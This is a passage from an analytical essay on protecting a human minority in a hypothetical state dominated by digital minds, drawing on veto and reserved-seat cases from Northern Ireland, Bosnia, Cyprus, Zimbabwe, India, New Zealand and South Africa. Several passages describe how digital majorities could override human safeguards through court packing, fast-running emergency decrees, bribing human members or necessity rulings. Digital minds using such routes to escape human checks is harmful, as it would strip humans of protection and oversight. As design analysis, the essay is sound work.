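All of these rules protect only what is in the constitution. The founders of the invented country might guarantee electricity but forget water, because nobody in their time expected data centers to compete with homes for it. An ordinary law giving data centers first claim on the rivers would need 51 votes, and humans could neither stop it nor pass a new law to deal with the problem. A constitutional right to an adequate income would help with falling wages, but only if courts could enforce it and the digital majority did not decide what "adequate" meant.

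Courts can change the effect of a guarantee without changing its wording. In 1937 the US Supreme Court began to uphold the kinds of economic regulation it had recently struck down, though the Constitution had not been amended. A court in the invented country might decide that two hours of power a day was enough for a household, or that a group of emulations sharing a server counted as a human household. The human members could not block such a ruling, because no bill or amendment would come before them.

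The digital majority would not need to persuade the existing judges if it could appoint enough new ones. If ordinary law set the number of judges, the assembly could expand a court of nine to 19 and quickly fill the ten new seats. Long terms protect judges from pressure, but they also keep the appointing government's choices in place for longer. This is why the plan to double tribunal terms in Myanmar would favor the present government.

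Emergency powers can suspend a guarantee without repealing it. To prevent a repeat of what happened in Myanmar, an emergency should end automatically unless human members agree to extend it, and no decree should be able to suspend the human veto. Even a short emergency could be dangerous, because digital officials running at a thousand times human speed would experience a day as almost three years and could reorganize much of the economy before human members met to discuss it.

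The majority could also replace the whole constitution. A well-drafted amendment rule would treat a new constitution as an amendment and require the same human consent. But the majority might call a convention that claimed authority directly from the people, 99% of whom would be digital. Chile, for example, held a referendum in 2020 on whether to write a new constitution, although voters later rejected both drafts. If a replacement took effect and officials obeyed it, the old amendment rule would no longer protect humans.

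### What courts would have to do

A blocking minority therefore depends on courts much more than a human chamber does. Everyone can see whether a chamber has approved a bill, but somebody has to judge whether a law violates a guarantee or amends the constitution in disguise. The courts would need the power to strike down ordinary laws, judging them by their effects as well as their titles. They would also need the power to order the government to act, for instance to restore electricity to homes or pay an income that the constitution guarantees.

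Humans would need easy access to these courts. If a challenge required 21 members of the assembly, the 20 human members could not bring one on their own. A single human member, or a modest number of human voters, should be able to bring a challenge. The court should also be able to suspend a law while it considers the case. If a law caused homes to lose power in winter, some residents could die before the court ruled.

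Courts need to review amendments too. Balaj and Muçaj note that courts in Germany, India, Slovakia and Kosovo have stopped constitutional amendments. In Kosovo in 2014, the speaker sent the proposed amendments on the army to the Constitutional Court before the assembly was due to vote. This early check would be useful to humans, because a court may find it easier to stop a proposal than to undo an amendment that most of the country has celebrated.

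The judges would also need protection from the majority. The constitution could fix the size of the court and require most human members to consent to each appointment. Either side could then paralyze the court by refusing every candidate, so the constitution would also need a way to keep seats filled, such as letting judges stay until their successors took office.

A court with these powers could also protect humans too much. Almost every economic law affects the price of electricity, and judges who read the guarantee broadly could give humans something close to a veto over all of them. Precise wording would limit this risk, but it would also make the constitution outdated sooner, and 1% of the voters could then block updates to it.

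## How often do group vetoes cause deadlock, and what reduces it?

A veto that can stop a law harmful to humans can also stop a law the whole country needs. Countries with group vetoes have deadlocked in three main ways. In the first, a group blocks a bill, but everything else keeps running. In the second, the parties cannot agree on who will fill an office that parliament or the government needs in order to work, such as speaker or prime minister. In the third, a group walks out and the institutions stop altogether. The last two can hold up hundreds of decisions that nobody opposed.

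The number of vetoes is a poor measure of deadlock unless one also knows what the bills were for and whether the country needed them. Sometimes a veto blocks a bill and works as intended, without causing deadlock, as when human members veto a law to ration electricity.

### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

When 30 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly sign a petition of concern, the proposal they object to needs support from both unionists and nationalists. McCulloch (2017), in *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems*, counts seven petitions before the Assembly's suspension in 2002, 33 between 2007 and 2011, and 118 between 2011 and 2016. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* counts 115 for the last period, on 31 bills and motions. Three more petitions fell short of 30 signatures, which probably explains the difference.

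The totals exaggerate the obstruction, because each amendment to a bill needs its own petition. Fourteen pieces of legislation accounted for 84% of the 115 petitions, and the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) petitioned against 47 amendments to a single welfare bill. Other petitions concerned matters that clearly divide unionists from nationalists, such as an Irish-language school and the British flag on driving licences. Petitions also blocked any penalty for three of the five members whom the Assembly's standards commissioner found guilty of misconduct between 2012 and 2016.

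McCulloch judged that a broad list of vital interests would have covered about 70% of the subjects of the 2011–2016 petitions. Another 12%, including welfare and same-sex marriage, were questions of equality with no specifically unionist or nationalist side, and the remaining 18% looked partisan. Such sorting requires judgment, but it suggests that most subjects were ones the petition was meant for.

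The best-known petition blocked a motion for same-sex marriage in November 2015. The Assembly voted 53 to 52 in favor, but the DUP had enough members to start a petition alone, and the motion failed for lack of unionist support. A DUP member told McCulloch that traditional marriage was a vital interest for most people in both communities. If that was true, it was a reason to trust an ordinary majority vote rather than a unionist veto. The British parliament later changed the law while the Assembly was suspended.

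The Northern Ireland Assembly still passed many laws despite its group veto, the petition of concern. Schwartz (2014), in *Petitions of Concern*, counted 86 between 2007 and early 2014, compared with 101 in Scotland, whose parliament had wider powers and no such veto. The comparison leaves out bills that nobody introduced because a petition seemed certain, and Schwartz accepts that their number is unknown.

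In 2020 the parties agreed to use petitions only as a last resort, and in 2022 the British parliament changed the rules. The 30 signatures must now come from more than one party, and at least 30 members must confirm the petition after a 14-day pause. Members can no longer use it to block disciplinary action.

Petitions had nearly disappeared by then, but only partly because of the reform. The Assembly shrank from 108 members to 90 in 2017, but a petition still needed 30 signatures, and no party has won 30 seats since. The only petition between 2020 and 2022, against a bill on integrated education, failed with 29 signatures.

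Meanwhile, the blocking moved to Northern Ireland's cabinet, the Executive, where any three ministers can demand a vote that needs both unionist and nationalist majorities. According to the *Written Evidence to the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee inquiry* (2023) from CAJ, a Belfast human rights group, ministers used this veto six times in 2020, as often as in the whole 2011–2016 term. Two of those votes concerned Covid-19 restrictions. CAJ thinks the recorded votes are only a small part of the effect, because ministers also drop plans they expect colleagues to block.

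Petitions have since returned. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* record that 32 members confirmed one in December 2025, against a motion seeking observer status for Northern Ireland in the European Parliament. Under the 2020 agreement, petitions were not supposed to apply to motions like this one, which had no legal force. But agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* explains that the Assembly had not yet written the necessary rules, and the motion failed in January 2026. In June another petition delayed a vote on raising the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14, according to the Irish Examiner's *Delay to vote on age of criminal responsibility after Northern Ireland incidents*. In November a third defeated a Sinn Féin bill on Irish-language education, as Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont*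 reported.

The cross-community rules also distribute power unevenly. Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026) reports calculations by Schwartz, who compared each party's voting power under these rules and under simple majority rule. Only the DUP gains power under the cross-community rules. Alliance, which is designated neither unionist nor nationalist, loses about 41 percentage points of absolute voting power. The calculation treats every coalition as equally likely, which is unrealistic in the Northern Ireland Assembly, but Alliance's disadvantage follows from the rules themselves.

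### Walkouts and suspensions

Resignations, rather than petitions, were the immediate cause of two of Northern Ireland's longest stoppages. The first minister and deputy first minister hold office jointly, so if one resigns, the other loses the post. Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin resigned as deputy first minister in January 2017, mainly in protest at the DUP's handling of an expensive renewable-heating scheme, and the institutions did not return until January 2020. They stopped again after Paul Givan of the DUP resigned as first minister in February 2022 over post-Brexit trade rules, and returned in February 2024.

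*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* counts the petition as one important factor in the suspensions. Disputes over petitions may well have damaged trust, but both parties could have walked out even if the petition had never existed. The reform of the petition became law within days of Givan's resignation, but it did not restore the Executive.

Parties can still walk out of Northern Ireland's power-sharing government. In October 2026, two DUP politicians urged their party to withdraw its deputy first minister in order to remove the first minister, Michelle O'Neill, according to The Irish Times' *Second DUP politician calls for collapse of Stormont to force Michelle O’Neill out* (2026). A month earlier, The Irish Times' *Stormont staggers on, but this is a dangerous moment for Northern Ireland* (2026) had found little appetite for bringing down power sharing.

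A walkout works in Belfast because the law prevents the remaining parties from governing alone. In the invented country, if the 20 human members left an assembly with no such rule, the 80 digital members would carry on without them. If the constitution required a human co-president, humans could shut down the government by withdrawing one person. But humans depend on hospitals, courts and income payments, and might suffer more from the shutdown than digital minds would. During Northern Ireland's suspensions, civil servants kept public services running and the British government made some decisions, but a sovereign country would have no outside government to step in.

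### Bosnia's two vetoes

Bosnia and Herzegovina has two group vetoes that work very differently. The 1995 Dayton peace agreement divided the country into two largely self-governing "entities": Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs, and the Federation, where most are Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) or Croats. In the state parliament's House of Representatives, 28 members come from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska.

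Under a rule called entity voting, a bill should have the support of at least a third of the members from each entity. If it does not, the house's leaders have three days to find a compromise. If they can't, two thirds of the members from either entity can defeat the bill by voting against it. Ten members from Republika Srpska, less than a quarter of the house, can therefore block a bill without giving a reason.

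The upper chamber, the House of Peoples, has five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb delegates. Three of a people's five delegates can declare that a bill would destroy a vital interest of that people. If most of another people's delegates object, a commission with one delegate from each people has five days to settle the dispute. If the commission fails, the Constitutional Court decides whether a vital interest is at stake and whether the bill threatens it.

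Members of parliament have used the first veto far more than the second. In a 2009 study of decision-making in the Bosnian parliament, Kasim Trnka and colleagues attributed more than half of the roughly 260 bill failures between 1997 and 2007 to entity voting. McCulloch counts only nine vital-interest disputes that the courts decided between 1996 and 2013, and the objecting group won four.

Both McCulloch and *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* suggest that having to justify a veto discourages its use. That is plausible, but Serb parties also had little need for the harder procedure while they could block bills through the easier one. The figures are consistent with both explanations, but they do suggest that making one veto hard to justify will achieve little if the same group holds another that it doesn't have to justify.

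Lijphart expected groups to use their vetoes sparingly because everyone wants to avoid deadlock. But Serb parties have often used entity voting to weaken the central state and strengthen their own entity, and a deadlocked parliament helps them do both. Most humans in the invented country would depend on the common government and so would have no reason to weaken it. Digital minds that could run themselves from private servers might have a reason, and a mutual veto would let them, too, block whatever the government needed.

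Reform has also been blocked. In April 2006, a package of constitutional amendments that would have confined the House of Peoples mainly to vital-interest questions won 26 votes in the lower house, two fewer than it needed. Some Bosniak politicians opposed the package because it left entity voting in place. All the main parties agree that the veto rules should change but disagree about how, and Serb parties resist changes that would weaken their protection.

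The Court has become part of the dispute. It has two judges from each people and three international judges. By 2025, according to *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies*, Serb politicians were refusing to appoint new Serb judges until the international judges were removed, and Republika Srpska had suspended the Court's rulings on its territory.

### Kosovo's missing speaker

Kosovo's deadlock in 2025 began when the new assembly could not elect a speaker, which it had to do before anything else. Vetëvendosje, the governing party of Prime Minister Albin Kurti, had won the February 9 election but held only 48 of the 120 seats, and electing a speaker took 61 votes. The other large Albanian parties refused to support Vetëvendosje's candidate, and Vetëvendosje refused for months to propose someone else. The assembly elected Dimal Basha on August 26, after more than fifty failed attempts.

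No minority veto caused those six months of delay. The minority's seats mattered only afterwards, because one of the deputy speakers must come from the members who hold Serb seats. Srpska Lista, which held nine of those ten seats, proposed its own candidates, but the assembly voted them down. On October 10 the assembly elected Nenad Rašić, the only Serb member from outside that party, and could begin work. Kurti then failed to form a government, and the country voted again in December.

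The second dispute shows that joint electorates have the same weakness for offices as for seats. If the whole assembly filled an office reserved for a human, digital members could install a human they liked, or leave the office empty and blame humans for the delay. A safer rule would let the human members fill the office by a fixed date, and let the assembly begin work even if they missed the deadline.

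### What comparisons across countries show

We can't learn from individual cases whether countries with group vetoes do worse than similar countries without them. The political scientist Kaare Strøm and several colleagues have tried to answer broader questions of this kind using data on power sharing around the world since 1975.

*Mutual Veto and Power-Sharing* (Ram and Strøm, 2014) finds that mutual vetoes are rare and that many of the countries that have them are ethnically divided and have recently been at war. Simply comparing countries with and without vetoes would therefore make vetoes look dangerous even if they helped. Ram and Strøm also argue that every group capable of wrecking the settlement must have a veto. That could mean giving vetoes to factions of digital minds as well as to humans.

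*Powersharing, Protection, and Peace* (Gates et al., 2016) divides power-sharing rules into three types. Inclusive rules, such as mutual vetoes and reserved seats, bring particular groups into decisions. Dispersive rules, such as federalism, give power to regions. Constraining rules, such as independent courts and guarantees of religious freedom, limit what any government can do to anyone. The study found that constraining rules were associated with a lower risk of civil war, but found no comparable benefit from the other two types.

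Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) used the same three types in *Safeguarding Democracy* to study how long democracies last. Constraining rules helped democracies survive in all settings. Inclusive rules helped only in countries that had recently had a civil conflict, where dispersive rules tended to make democracies less stable.

These results appear to favor courts and constitutional guarantees over group vetoes, but inclusive rules are a mixed category, and too few countries have a mutual veto for the studies to show much about the veto alone. Independent courts may also be easier to maintain in countries that are already peaceful. The researchers adjusted for many differences between countries, but they could not assign constitutions at random.

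The results also may not hold for digital minds. None of the countries studied had a minority whose share of the population shrank every year because the majority could copy itself. It is also doubtful that a country where humans and digital minds had never fought would count as "post-conflict", so the most favorable finding about inclusive rules might not apply.

### Lists, triggers and reasons

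The most common proposal for reducing deadlock is to limit a veto to a list of vital interests. Schwartz has recommended such a list for Northern Ireland, covering language and symbols, the legacy of the conflict, and the institutions of the peace agreement. McCulloch prefers a permissive veto, which a group may use on any subject. The powerful tend to write the lists and may leave out what matters to others. New issues also arise that a list may not cover. A plan for a major road between Londonderry and Dublin looked like ordinary infrastructure but became an issue between unionists and nationalists because it would tie Londonderry more closely to the Irish Republic.

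By McCulloch's figures, 70% of the subjects in the busiest period would have qualified for a list anyway, so a list would have excluded at most 30%, including same-sex marriage. A list also doesn't prevent a group from using a veto on one subject to win something on another. Turkish Cypriots did this with taxes in 1961, even though taxation was on their list.

A list would be harder to write for humans than for a linguistic minority. Few bills affect which language schools use, but almost every bill about energy, land, wages or computing affects what humans need to live.

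Raising the number of signatures needed to trigger a vote by groups is simpler, and McCulloch supports it alongside a permissive veto. If five of the 20 human members could demand such a vote, a small faction could hold up everything. If it took 11, hardliners would have to persuade colleagues first. But a higher threshold is easier to defeat by bribery. Digital parties would need 16 human members to refuse to sign if the threshold were five, but only ten if it were 11.

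Requiring signatures from two parties for a veto, as Northern Ireland now does, should prevent some purely partisan vetoes. Schwartz told the 2026 seminar that the rule widens the range of policies that can pass. It would suit humans only if they had several parties. If one party held all 20 human seats, humans could not use their veto until that party split in two, perhaps only on paper.

McCulloch would also require a group to explain what harm a bill would do. A group can easily meet this requirement if nobody has to judge its explanation. Northern Ireland's parties accepted the requirement in principle in 2015 and again in 2020. By September 2016, they had not sent the first version of the rule to the speaker. The 1998 peace agreement had already provided for a special committee to examine whether a disputed bill violated equality or human rights, but according to CAJ, no petition had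 led to one as of January 2023.

The 14-day pause gives the parties time to bargain, but it did not change the outcome of the petitions against the European motion or the Irish-language bill. Two cases are weak evidence, and both concerned national identity, an issue on which politicians find it especially hard to win support for compromise.

### Who should judge a veto?

Levy and O'Flynn propose an independent umpire that would review disputed vetoes using a proportionality test, which many courts already use to decide whether a law limits rights too much. The umpire would ask four questions:

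1. Is the aim legitimate?
2. Would the measure actually serve that aim?
3. Could a less harmful measure serve it equally well?
4. Do the benefits justify the remaining harm?

The bill's supporters and the group using the veto would both have to justify themselves, since either might be acting in bad faith. In a normal rights case, only the government has to do so.

Suppose the digital parties defend the rationing bill as a way to prevent blackouts. That aim is legitimate, and cutting the supply to homes would help a little. If homes use 1% of the country's electricity, halving their supply frees 0.5%. Data centers could save the same amount by cutting their own use by about 0.5%, which would probably do much less harm. The bill therefore fails the third question, and the umpire upholds the human veto.

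If humans vetoed a new reactor on empty land only to get a larger household payment, the umpire would overrule them. That would prevent a deadlock, but it would also take away the leverage humans need to obtain new laws. To compensate them for that loss, the umpire would need the power to order remedies as well as to approve or reject vetoes, which would bring it close to governing.

The test gives the least guidance on its last question. An umpire might have to compare a cold winter for ten million humans with a slower life for 990 million digital minds. If the umpire simply added up the effects, the digital minds could win because there are more of them, and the veto exists to keep the larger group from winning every dispute that way.

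*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* proposes a different test, based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason. A group could use its veto only if it had reasons that people outside the group ought to accept. It would still decide for itself what its vital interests were, but a vital interest alone would not justify a veto. The article suggests using human rights law to make the test more definite.

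The article's own example shows that this kind of veto can fail to prevent later harm. A community that has suffered discrimination by local councils wants to veto a bill that would let councils allocate public housing. The veto fails because international law protects the right to adequate housing but doesn't specify which level of government should provide it. If the councils then discriminate, the community must seek a remedy afterwards. Humans could face the same problem if a bill handed control of the electricity grid to boards elected by digital voters, since the bill itself would violate no one's rights and the harm would come later.

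Schwartz argued in 2014 that almost none of Northern Ireland's petitions would have succeeded if reviewers had applied the European Convention on Human Rights strictly, but almost any decision would have been open to challenge if they had applied a broad duty to promote equality. At the 2026 seminar, Schwartz suggested a middle course, in which a veto on a listed subject such as language would be valid unless the veto's opponents could show that the measure did no appreciable harm to the group. The petition against the Irish-language education bill might have failed by that standard.

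Such a presumption would be safer for humans than having to prove harm in advance. Human rights law would also need rewriting before it could serve as a neutral standard, because its treaties were written to protect human beings. Digital citizens could hardly accept a test that gave their interests no weight.

The choice of umpire might matter more than the choice of test. Levy and O'Flynn prefer a commission or a small panel of citizens to a court, because a court that settles political disputes may lose the public's trust in its other work. But a panel of 100 chosen by lot in the invented country would contain one human on average, and a panel split equally between humans and digital minds could itself deadlock. Bosnia's international judges were meant to solve this problem, and humans and digital minds might also look for outsiders in another country. They would have to find a country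 that its own humans and digital minds both trusted to be fair.

### Delay between fast and slow minds

No legislature has had members who think at very different speeds, so we can only infer how this would affect deadlock. Digital citizens who thought a thousand times faster than humans might consider a 14-day pause a deadlock, even if the human members were working as fast as they could.

Being slower than digital minds could make humans stronger negotiators. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), Ariel Rubinstein analyzed two sides that take turns proposing how to divide a gain. Each side loses something by waiting, so the more patient one gets the larger share. If offers come quickly, the human share is *d* / (*h* + *d*), where *h* and *d* are the rates per calendar year at which humans and digital minds discount the future. These rates differ if both sides dislike waiting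 equally per year of their own experience but digital minds run faster. At ten times human speed, *d* is ten times *h*, and humans get 10/11 of the gain. At a thousand times human speed, humans get 99.9%.

Real bargaining would probably be much less favorable to humans than in the model. In the model, nobody gains anything until the two sides agree, but under a veto the old law stays in force and the data centers keep running. Digital minds could work on something else or switch themselves off while they waited for an answer, but humans could not wait if their homes had no heating in January.

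Digital parties' speed would also help them during the pause before a petition is confirmed. Under Northern Ireland's rule, members confirm a petition after 14 days, which gives them time to reconsider. The same 14 days would give fast digital lobbyists decades of working time to prepare an argument, a threat or a bribe for each wavering human. Human members could confirm by secret ballot so that nobody who bribed them could check how they voted, but their own voters could not check either.

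Shortening the pause would only shift the burden to humans, who need time to read and consult. A constitution could instead reduce the number of bills that have to wait. Human members might approve whole categories in advance, such as rules for software that no human uses, and keep the right to withdraw approval. They could also have AI systems sort the remaining bills, but they would then depend on those systems to notice the dangerous ones.

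Some crises would leave no time for a human vote. If a fault were spreading through the power grid, the government would have to act within seconds. The constitution could allow this under a short emergency order limited to reversible steps, so the government could disconnect a town to save the grid but could not dismantle the town's power station.

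## When are protected seats and vetoes abolished or overrun?

If the digital majority found waiting for human consent intolerable, it might try to abolish the requirement. Human majorities have removed such rules by amending the constitution, letting them expire, or governing as if they no longer existed. In Fiji and Myanmar, the soldiers who overthrew the constitution belonged to the group it protected. In Cyprus and Zimbabwe, the majority ended the guarantees, though only Zimbabwe's did so lawfully.

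### Cyprus and the lapsed taxes

Cyprus became independent from Britain in August 1960 under a constitution whose main terms Britain, Greece and Turkey had settled the year before. About 18% of the population was Turkish Cypriot, and nearly all the rest was Greek Cypriot. Turkish Cypriots voted separately and elected 15 of the 50 members of the House of Representatives, or 30%. They also elected a vice president, who could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defense and security. The constitution promised them 30% of civil service posts and 40% of the army.

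Laws on taxes, elections and municipalities needed separate majorities of the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members who voted. Eight Turkish Cypriot members could therefore stop a tax that the other 42 members supported. Nobody could lawfully change this, even if both communities agreed, because the constitution declared its basic articles unamendable. A court with one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a neutral foreign president was to settle disputes. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the whole arrangement by treaty, and each could act alone to restore it if they could not act together.

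The tax laws that Cyprus inherited from the colonial government were due to expire at the end of 1960, and the House extended them for three months. In March 1961 the Turkish Cypriot members refused a further extension. The government was slow to give Turkish Cypriots their share of civil service posts, and taxes were the members' best leverage, though they had no great objection to the taxes themselves. The laws lapsed, but the president, Archbishop Makarios, told officials to keep collecting the money.

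A new income tax bill failed in December 1961, again for lack of a Turkish Cypriot majority. Each community had its own elected chamber for education, culture and religion, and these chambers began to tax the incomes of their own communities instead. This kept some money coming in, but the richer community no longer shared its income tax with the poorer one. The same solution would be ruinous for humans if digital minds earned most of the country's income, because only taxes on humans would fund human schools and hospitals.

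Other disputes followed the same course. In October 1961 the vice president, Fazıl Küçük, vetoed a plan for an army of mixed units. Makarios responded by not creating an army, and both communities built up their own armed groups. The law that gave the main towns separate Greek and Turkish municipalities expired at the end of 1962. Each side tried to replace it without the other, and in April 1963 the constitutional court found both replacements invalid. The court's neutral president, a German law professor, resigned soon afterwards.

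On November 30, 1963, Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. They would have abolished the president's and vice president's vetoes and the separate majorities in the House, merged the municipalities and the courts, and cut the Turkish Cypriot share of civil service posts to match their share of the population. A few were concessions to the Turkish Cypriots, such as letting the vice president stand in for an absent president. Turkey rejected the proposals in mid-December, and fighting broke out in Nicosia on December 21. By the following August, the fighting had killed more than 500 people, about two thirds of them Turkish Cypriots, and some 25,000 Turkish Cypriots had fled to armed enclaves.

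The Turkish Cypriot members, ministers and vice president stopped taking part in the government. Greek Cypriots say these officials walked out, and Turkish Cypriots say they were forced out. The remaining members then passed laws without them, including one that merged the country's highest courts. In 1964 the new supreme court upheld this on the ground of necessity, reasoning that a state must be able to function even when its constitution makes that impossible. A digital majority could use the same argument if human members boycotted the invented assembly or were prevented from attending.

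Cyprus never abolished the seats reserved for Turkish Cypriots. The House has since grown to 80 seats, and the 24 (30%) that the constitution still reserves for Turkish Cypriots are all empty.

Greek Cypriots have often blamed the vetoes for the collapse, and the tax dispute gives them a good argument, but the state might have failed with a weaker veto too, because both communities had armed groups and little commitment to it. Many Greek Cypriot leaders had fought for union with Greece and saw the constitution as imposed by foreign governments, while many Turkish Cypriot leaders preferred partition. Neither community had voted on the constitution.

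### Zimbabwe's twenty white seats

The constitution that ended white rule in Rhodesia in 1980 happened to use the same numbers as the invented country. Voters on a "white roll", which also included Asian and mixed-race citizens, elected 20 of the 100 members of the House of Assembly. White people made up about 3% of the population.

The reserved seats gave white Zimbabweans almost no power over ordinary laws. Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU–PF, won 57 seats in the first election and could pass bills alone, so the white members' Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voting power, was 0. The amendment rule gave them more protection. For seven years the House could abolish the white seats only by a unanimous vote, so a single white member could block the change. After that, an amendment would need 70 votes in the House, and 80 members came from outside the white roll.

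In Zimbabwe's 1985 election, about 34,000 people voted for the 20 white seats and about 2.9 million voted for the other 80. A white-roll vote therefore counted roughly 21 times as much as any other, close to the ratio of 25 in the invented country. White voters gave 15 of their seats to the party of Ian Smith, who had led Rhodesia's white government as prime minister during the war against Mugabe's forces. Mugabe took this as proof that white voters had not accepted majority rule and promised to abolish the seats.

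The seven years ended in April 1987. That August the House voted to remove the seats, with votes from other parties helping ZANU–PF pass the threshold of 70. The remaining members then filled the 20 vacancies with ZANU–PF nominees. Several were white, but white voters had no special part in choosing them.

The government had obeyed the rule exactly while showing little respect for other limits on its power. Between 1983 and 1987 its soldiers killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where most people supported a rival party. Respect for constitutional government therefore seems a poor explanation for why it waited to remove the white seats. The seats did it little harm, it needed foreign aid and white farmers' exports, and it knew when the protection would end.

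White Zimbabweans suffered their greatest losses much later, over land. A separate clause required the government to pay prompt and adequate compensation for any farm it took, and for ten years, until 1990, this clause too could be changed only by unanimous vote. In 2000 parliament amended the constitution to let the state take farmland without paying for the land itself, and most of the country's roughly 4,000 white commercial farmers lost their farms over the next few years. Twenty seats would not have been enough to block that amendment. For humans, a clause guaranteeing electricity or income might matter more than reserved seats, and it would need to last at least as long.

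### One expiry date, two results in India

India's constitution of 1950 let the president appoint up to two members of the lower house from the Anglo-Indian community, descended mainly from European men and Indian women, if voters had not elected enough of them. State governors had a similar power. These appointments and the seats reserved for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes were due to end after ten years, but Parliament repeatedly extended them, ten years at a time.

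In December 2019, India's parliament passed a constitutional amendment that extended the Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe seats until 2030 but not the Anglo-Indian appointments, which lapsed in January 2020. The government said the 2011 census had found only 296 Anglo-Indians in the country. Community leaders called the figure absurd and said the community numbered in the hundreds of thousands, but no member of either house voted against the amendment.

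This is the closest to a controlled comparison among these cases, because the same parliament dealt with the same kind of expiry date in a single amendment. The Scheduled Castes and Tribes have too many votes for any large party to offend them, while Anglo-Indians cast fewer than one vote in two thousand. The number of votes may not be the whole explanation, since the groups differ in other ways, including the much worse discrimination that the Scheduled Castes and Tribes still face. But humans with 1% of the vote should expect to be treated more like Anglo-Indians when their seats come up for renewal.

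The Indian rule also required the protected group's supporters to act to keep the seats. The Anglo-Indian appointments ended because parliament did nothing, whereas Zimbabwe's seats would have continued after April 1987 if parliament had done nothing. If human seats must have a date attached, humans would be safer with a date after which the seats could be abolished than with one on which they would expire unless renewed.

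### New Zealand's Māori seats after the 2026 election

New Zealand's parliament created four seats for Māori, the country's indigenous people, in 1867, intending them to last five years. It extended the "experiment" in 1872 and made it permanent in 1876, according to NZHistory's *Early elections*. The seats initially underrepresented Māori. Each European seat represented about 3,500 people in 1867 and each Māori seat 12,500, according to the online encyclopedia Te Ara. At the European rate, Māori would have had 14 seats.

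New Zealand now has seven Māori seats, and the number rises and falls with the number of Māori who choose to enroll for them, as The Spinoff's *How many Maori seats should there be in parliament* explains. The law entrenches some of the country's electoral rules, which can change only with the votes of 75% of members of parliament or a majority in a referendum. It does not entrench the Māori seats, so a simple majority in parliament could have abolished them at any time in the past century and a half.

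In 1986 a royal commission recommended the mixed-member proportional system that New Zealand now uses, in which each party's share of the national vote roughly determines its number of seats. The commission thought Māori would no longer need separate seats under that system. But, as Jones (2026) points out in *The Māori seats aren't the problem with MMP*, it also recognized that the seats made some members directly accountable to Māori voters, and it wanted Māori and the government to settle the constitutional position of Māori together. Parliament adopted the new system in 1993 and kept the Māori seats.

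Opponents have since argued that the seats give Māori too much. An essay published by the New Zealand Business Roundtable (2008) described them as a temporary measure that had outlived its purpose, and discussed them under the heading "Discriminatory privilege". According to Te Ara, Māori were 22% of members of parliament and 15% of the population by 2014. Most of those members did not hold Māori seats, so abolishing the seats would not have removed them.

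New Zealand's National Party fought the 2008 election on a promise to phase out the Māori seats. After winning, it made an agreement with the Māori Party, which held five of them, and dropped the plan. The Māori Party's members had protected the seats by being useful to the government. Humans in reserved seats would lose that kind of leverage if one digital party won a majority on its own.

The dispute over the Māori seats has resumed. In the general election of November 7, 2026, some parties won more local seats than their share of the national vote justified. The extra seats, called an overhang, enlarged parliament from 120 members to 130. *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026) attributes six of the ten to National and four to Te Pāti Māori, formerly the Māori Party. David Seymour, the leader of the ACT party, blamed the Māori seats for the overhang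 and said that ACT might demand a binding referendum on abolishing them. He suggested November 2027, in time for the 2029 election, according to *David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum* (Oliver, 2026).

Whether that happens depends on the coalition talks. National, ACT and New Zealand First hold 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, and need the seven members of a new centrist party, Opportunity. *What Māori policy will be on the table in coalition negotiations?* (Rātana, 2026) sets out the four parties' positions. New Zealand First campaigned for a referendum. National's leader, Christopher Luxon, has said the seats don't make much sense, but a referendum is not a priority for his party. Opportunity opposes abolition but might still accept a vote on it. The talks were continuing in early December.

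Parties' positions on the Māori seats have tended to follow their interests. New Zealand First won all five seats in 1996 and, according to The Spinoff's *The Maori seats explained*, voted for the first reading of a 2019 bill to entrench them. National may now have a reason to hesitate over abolishing them. In *Without the Māori seats, National would probably not have an overhang*, the pollster David Farrar (2026) used the provisional results to estimate that if voters on the Māori roll joined the general one, National would probably lose nine local seats and might lose four more, because most of those voters support the left.

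This kind of self-interest would do little to protect humans. If human voters joined the digital electorate, they could change the result in an average constituency only if the margin was below one percentage point, so few digital parties would keep a separate human roll just to keep them out.

### South Africa's exchange of a veto for rights

The National Party, which had ruled South Africa under apartheid, negotiated with the African National Congress (ANC) from 1990 to 1993 knowing that it would lose any free election. White people made up about an eighth of the population. The party at first wanted a permanent share in government, with a collective presidency that decided by consensus and an upper house that gave smaller parties far more weight than their share of the vote. Either would have amounted to a white veto. The ANC refused, and talks broke down in 1992, partly over how large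 a majority a new constitution should need.

Joe Slovo, a leader of the South African Communist Party and an ally of the ANC, helped break the deadlock by proposing "sunset clauses", which would share power for a fixed period and then end. Under the interim constitution of 1993, any party with 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim places in the cabinet for five years, and any party with 80 could name a deputy president. F. W. de Klerk, the outgoing president, had given up the veto, so cabinet members were to seek consensus, but the majority could decide if they could not agree.

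In return his party got an interim constitution with a bill of rights, 34 principles that the final constitution had to respect, and a new Constitutional Court that had to certify that it did. In September 1996 the court sent the first text back for changes. By then the National Party had left the government, three years before its entitlement ran out, complaining that it had too little influence. It won 82 seats in 1994 and 28 in 1999, and it dissolved in 2005.

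South Africa's bill of rights outlived the party that had bargained for it. It protects everyone's property, and changing it takes 267 votes in the National Assembly. In December 2021 the ANC tried to amend the property clause to make it easier to take land without compensation, but got only 204 votes. White voters and their parties could not have stopped the amendment alone. It failed because a radical party that wanted all land under state control also voted against it, considering it too weak. In January 2025 the president signed an ordinary law that allows expropriation without compensation in some circumstances. The government says the existing clause permits this.

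South Africa is the most hopeful of these cases for a minority that once ruled. People outside the minority have reason to defend a right that belongs to everyone, and opponents can less easily present its repeal as the end of a privilege. But a general right to property would help digital minds who owned data centers as much as humans who owned homes. Digital voters would have less reason of their own to defend a right to food or breathable air, because it would protect only beings that eat and breathe.

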